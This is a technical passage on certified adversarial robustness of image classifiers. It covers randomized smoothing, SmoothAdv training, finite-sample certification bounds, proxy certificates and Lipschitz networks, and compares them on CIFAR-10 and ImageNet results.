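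The formula also assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining votes go to a single rival class. If the runner-up's probability p_B is known, the radius is σ/2 times (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this gives 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues use the simpler version because they found that one rival class usually gets most of the remaining votes.

### Training the smoothed classifier

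The theorem holds no matter how the base classifier was trained, but an ordinary network classifies noisy images badly, so its smoothed version would be of little use. Cohen and colleagues therefore train on noisy images, which takes about as long as ordinary training.

SmoothAdv, which Salman, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* in 2019, brings back the min-max problem. Let F(x) be the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The inner problem is to find the change that most reduces the average of F over the noise:

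$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;-\log\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[F(x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

The average has no formula, so Salman and colleagues replace it with the mean over m noise draws. For each image, training works like this:

1. Draw m noise vectors.
2. Take T steps of projected gradient ascent on δ. At each step, average F over the same m vectors, take the negative logarithm and compute its gradient.
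3. Add the m vectors to the attacked image, and train the network on the resulting m noisy copies.

The gradient estimate is biased because the logarithm of a sample mean is not, on average, the logarithm of the true mean. Suppose F is 0.9 for half of the noise draws and 0.1 for the other half. The true average is 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. With one draw, the estimated loss is either 0.11 or 2.30, for an average of 1.20. With two draws the average estimate is 0.95, and with eight it is 0.74.

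The bias can reverse the direction of the attack. In one dimension, suppose there are two equally likely noise draws, one where F is 0.9 with slope 0.3 and one where F is 0.1 with slope −0.2. The true gradient of the loss is −0.05/0.5 = −0.1. The gradient from a single draw is either −0.3/0.9 = −0.33 or 0.2/0.1 = 2, which averages 0.83, because draws on which the network does badly have too much influence.

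The gradient of the averaged F also equals the average of F(x + δ + η) times η/σ², which gives an alternative estimate that is unbiased and doesn't require differentiating the network. Salman and colleagues found that attacks using this estimate were weak and suspected that its variance was too high. A rough calculation supports this explanation. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and F near 0.5, the noise in one draw's estimate has a length of about 55, while the true gradient is never longer than 0.8. Reducing the noise to a length of 0.8 would require averaging about 4,800 draws, so a biased estimate with low variance is more useful here.

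Training time grows in proportion to the number of noise draws. With T attack steps and m draws, each image needs (T + 1) × m forward-backward passes, or 88 for ten steps and eight draws. Salman and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 draws on CIFAR-10 and found that more draws tended to give higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet they used only one draw, with an attack of one or two steps. With one draw, SmoothAdv is adversarial training on a noisy image, so the ImageNet gains below can't come from a good estimate of the smoothed gradient.

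| Euclidean radius | ImageNet: noise only | ImageNet: SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10: noise only | CIFAR-10: SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 45% | 22% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 28% | 7% | 18% |

The table shows certified accuracy in 2019. Each figure comes from the best network for that radius, chosen from a large grid of settings, and the ImageNet figures cover only 500 test images. This probably inflates SmoothAdv's results a little, but not by enough to explain gains of 7 to 16 points.

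A Euclidean certificate also covers any box that fits inside the certified ball. For CIFAR-10, the box with ε = 2/255 fits in a ball of radius 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of test images at that radius. This is higher than the 65.1% that AD-CERT reached with exact certificates in 2026, although the smoothed network probably benefited from extra training data. At ε = 8/255 the ball must have a radius of 1.74, where SmoothAdv certified about 25%, well below AD-CERT's 35.8% and SortNet's 40.4%. A ball that contains the whole box also contains many changes that the box does not allow, so smoothing is a poor choice against large changes to every pixel.

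### How many draws an attacker needs

The attacker also has to estimate the smoothed gradient. When Salman and colleagues attacked the networks of Cohen and colleagues with one noise draw per step, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. The attack grew stronger as the number of draws rose to 128, but hardly improved beyond that. Testing a randomised defence with too few draws therefore makes it look more robust than it is.

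Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied this for networks that average their outputs over several draws of random weights, dropout or input noise. They also found that using more draws to compute an attack strengthens it, but the number of draws used for the prediction hardly affected accuracy under attack. With attacks based on 100 draws, a dropout network for CIFAR-10 had 47.2% accuracy when it predicted from one draw and 47.0% when it predicted from 100.

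Averaging more draws aligns the network's gradient better with the attacker's estimate, but it also shortens the gradient, so it does not necessarily make the network easier to attack. Suppose two draws have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the attack moves along (1, 0). Each gradient has length 3.16 and is mostly perpendicular to the attack. Their average, (1, 0), points exactly along the attack but has length 1. In all three cases, the output changes at a rate of 1 along the attack.

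Däubener and Fischer's own data contain an exception to this result. For one type of network with random weights, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 48.0% as the number of draws increased from 1 to 100, though accuracy on unaltered images rose even more. They also note that their theory doesn't apply directly to the voting rule of Cohen and colleagues, which counts classes instead of averaging outputs. In that setting, the smoothed classifier is defined by exact probabilities, so the number of draws changes how much one can prove about the classifier but not the classifier itself.

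### Certifying from a finite sample

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate needs a lower bound on it that is rarely too high. Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies, and guess that the most frequent class is the winner.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how many fall in the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. They use α = 0.001.
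4. If the bound is above one half, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

A wrong guess in step 1 does not weaken the guarantee, since the guessed class then usually fails step 4. The guess needs its own draws because reusing them in the test would favour whichever class was overrepresented by chance. For example, if two classes each have a probability of exactly one half, neither should be certified. Separate draws keep the chance of certifying one to at most α, but with shared draws it could be 2α, because a chance excess of either class would be enough to produce a certificate.

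Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound. If k of n copies fall in the guessed class, the bound is the value p at which a count of k or more would have probability α:

$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p)\ge k\big)=\alpha$$

Any smaller p would make the observed count even less likely. For example, if 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.976 and the radius is 1.98σ, compared with 2.33σ if p_A were known to be 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 2.29σ. Fewer draws therefore reduce the certified radius without making the certificate less reliable. Smoothing has to bound only one number per input, whereas the geometric-mean certificate for random projections needs thousands of norms to be right at once.

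The largest possible radius comes from a unanimous vote. The probability of n agreeing copies is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n) and the radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

| Draws | Bound on p_A if all agree (α = 0.001) | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

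Even if the base classifier returned the same class for every input, 100,000 draws could not certify a radius above 3.81σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 draws, but the formula gives 218,000. The 3.81σ cap explains why their certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero. With σ = 0.25, the cap is 0.95, and certified accuracy falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1.

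Certifying one image on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At those speeds, the CIFAR-10 test set would take 42 hours and 50,000 ImageNet images would take two months.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs far fewer draws. With 100 draws, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains unless the leading class is clearly ahead. If two classes split 100 votes, the leader needs at least 67. The procedure abstained on 12% of test images with 100 draws and on 1% with 10,000.

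The certificate does not protect against forced abstention. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may have only slightly more than half the votes. An adversary who moves the input there can make the prediction procedure abstain most of the time, even though the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same.

### A failure probability of 0.001 over 10,000 inputs

The failure probability α applies to each run of the procedure. A false certificate is possible only where the smoothed classifier is not robust at the reported radius. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.25. If the smoothed classifier is not robust on the other 3,900 or so, at most about four of them would receive a false certificate on average.

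Cohen and colleagues also derive a correction for this. For m test images with a measured certified accuracy of a, the true certified accuracy on those images is, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no lower than

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(a-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.001, the correction lowers the 61% on CIFAR-10 to 60.8% and the 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0%. It accounts only for the random noise, not for the choice of test images, which is the larger source of error in a sample of 500.

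Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates to be true can set α to one in ten million. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is false is then at most 0.001. With 100,000 draws, this lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

Running the procedure repeatedly on one input and keeping the largest radius is more dangerous. After 1,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one radius was too large could be as high as 63%. A system that lets users resubmit an input should store the first result or divide α among the attempts.

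### Using fewer draws

Drawing a fixed 100,000 samples is wasteful when testing whether an input is robust at only one chosen radius. With σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, p_A has to exceed Φ(1) = 0.841. Forty unanimous draws are enough to show this at α = 0.001. Only inputs with p_A close to 0.841 need a large sample.

We don't know in advance which inputs are easy. Recomputing the Clopper-Pearson bound after every draw and stopping at the first favourable result would break the guarantee, because each look adds a chance of error. A simple remedy is to look only four times, after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 draws, and to allow each look a failure probability of 0.00025. If the first 100 draws are unanimous, sampling can then stop at the first look with a radius of 1.41σ. The largest radius possible at the last look falls from 3.81σ to 3.77σ. Giving up early needs no correction, since abstaining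 never produces a false certificate.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, does this more efficiently with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. One can therefore check the bound after every draw and stop at any time. Voráček shows that this method uses an optimal number of draws to decide whether an input is robust at a given radius.

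Voráček also tightens the Clopper-Pearson bound. Because counts are whole numbers, the standard bound usually fails with probability below α. A randomised version closes this gap using a random number U between 0 and 1. When all n draws agree, the standard randomised construction replaces α^(1/n) with (α/U)^(1/n), which is never smaller. For 1,000 draws and U = 0.5, the radius rises from 2.46σ to 2.50σ. This gain requires no more draws but is small, so early stopping matters much more for the running time.

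### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the certification step to a single forward pass by weakening the guarantee. Their method, ProxC, replaces the full certificate with a quick test, the proxy. The proxy adds one noise draw to the input and checks whether the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. All the expensive work goes into choosing λ beforehand:

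1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs from the distribution that the system will face.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of them at the chosen radius r.
3. Add one noise draw to each input that failed, and record the network's score.
4. Choose the smallest λ that lets through an acceptably small number of these failures.

If the target error rate is α = 5%, the acceptable rate in step 4 must be lower, because an attacker can raise the score. Moving an input by r can increase the proxy's chance of approving it from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the same argument that gave the certified radius. For r = 0.12 and σ = 0.5, a rate of 2.97% on clean inputs can grow to 5% under attack. With 500 calibration inputs, the method therefore allows 13 false approvals.

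The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs and the choice of calibration set. At most 5% of all inputs are both approved and given a different label because of an attack within the radius. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of those could be wrongly approved.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5. In the fallback version, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input.

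| Method | Share of inputs approved | Passes to certify | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | 779 | 829 |

Certified accuracy was 56.1% with smoothing and 48.5% with the proxy alone. The proxy reduces computation 1,950-fold for the certification step but only 39-fold overall, because the system still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label. The fallback version approves more inputs than smoothing does because it adds the proxy's false approvals. Its reported average of 779 passes to certify also looks slightly low. If the proxy rejects 43.9% of inputs, the average should be about 857, whereas 779 matches a rejection rate of 39.9% reported elsewhere in the paper.

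The comparison uses a fixed number of draws for smoothing, which inflates the saving. At this radius, p_A only has to exceed 0.61, and 14 unanimous draws would prove that at α = 0.001. With early stopping, many inputs could get their own certificate in about as many passes as the proxy uses for the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues leave this combination to future work, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

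The proxy also loses more accuracy as the radius grows. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for the ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model). A diffusion model removes noise from the transformer's input, so the transformer needs no training on noisy images. The results in the last column use a less conservative threshold, chosen with 20,000 noise draws per calibration input.

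| Radius | ResNet-50: smoothing | ResNet-50: proxy | Transformer: smoothing | Transformer: proxy | Transformer: proxy, more calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 55.2% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 51.6% | 34.0% | 42.1% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | 48.2% | none | 35.1% |

At radius 0.75, the acceptable rate on clean inputs drops to 0.08%. The basic method would need about 1,200 calibration inputs to establish a rate that low, but Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500, so the proxy had to reject everything.

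### What an attacker gains from a marginal guarantee

Even if an attacker chooses the input, the full smoothing certificate has at most a one in a thousand chance of being false on each run. The proxy's marginal guarantee covers worst-case changes to each input within the radius, but it holds only if the attacker can't choose which inputs arrive.

A real attacker can often choose which input to attack. For example, someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter could search a large collection for images that are easy to alter and that the proxy approves. All of these attacks could succeed without violating the 5% guarantee, as long as such images are rare in ordinary traffic.

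The errors are unevenly spread across classes and scores. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, 12% of approvals for cats and deer were false, meaning that the full certificate had rejected the input, compared with 4% for ships. On ImageNet, the false-approval rate was 4.3% in the worst 100 classes and zero in the best 100. Inputs with scores just above the threshold had a rate of 10 to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the tenth of inputs with the highest scores. These figures overstate the number of successful attacks, because some inputs without a full certificate are robust anyway, but an attacker could still use them to choose targets.

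Repeated attempts also help the attacker, because the proxy draws new noise for every query. An altered input with a 5% chance of approval per query would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a gradient method designed for smoothed classifiers, and false approvals stayed below 2% on average at every radius. This supports the guarantee for typical inputs, but they didn't test it against an attacker who selects the inputs. They recommend the method for uses that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. It seems unsuitable as the only defence against a determined attacker.

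### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network gives an exact certificate in one forward pass, without any sampling, because its layers limit how fast the outputs can change. If moving the input by a distance t moves the vector of outputs by at most t, the gap between two outputs changes by at most √2 t. An image whose top two outputs are 2.0 and 1.5 therefore keeps its label within a distance of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35.

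Limiting the layers also lowers accuracy, because it restricts what the network can learn. Zargarbashi and colleagues list published certified accuracies for ImageNet at radius 0.14. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, reaches 41.2% with 2 billion weights and 40.3% with 1 billion. LiResNet, from 2023, reaches 35.0%. Smoothing reaches 56.1% at the same radius with a ResNet-50, which has only about 25 million weights.

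Counting forward passes makes the Lipschitz networks look faster than they are. If the work per pass grew in proportion to the number of weights, one pass through the larger LipNeXt would take as much computation as 80 passes through a ResNet-50. That is more than the proxy's 51 passes but far fewer than the 2,000 that smoothing uses. Early stopping could bring smoothing into the same range on easy inputs.

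LipNeXt is the better choice when an attacker can choose the inputs and try many times, because its certificate has no failure probability for the attacker to exploit. Smoothing certifies about 15 more images per hundred than LipNeXt, and its failure probability can be made very small with little loss of radius. The proxy certifies about seven more per hundred than LipNeXt, but only with a marginal guarantee.
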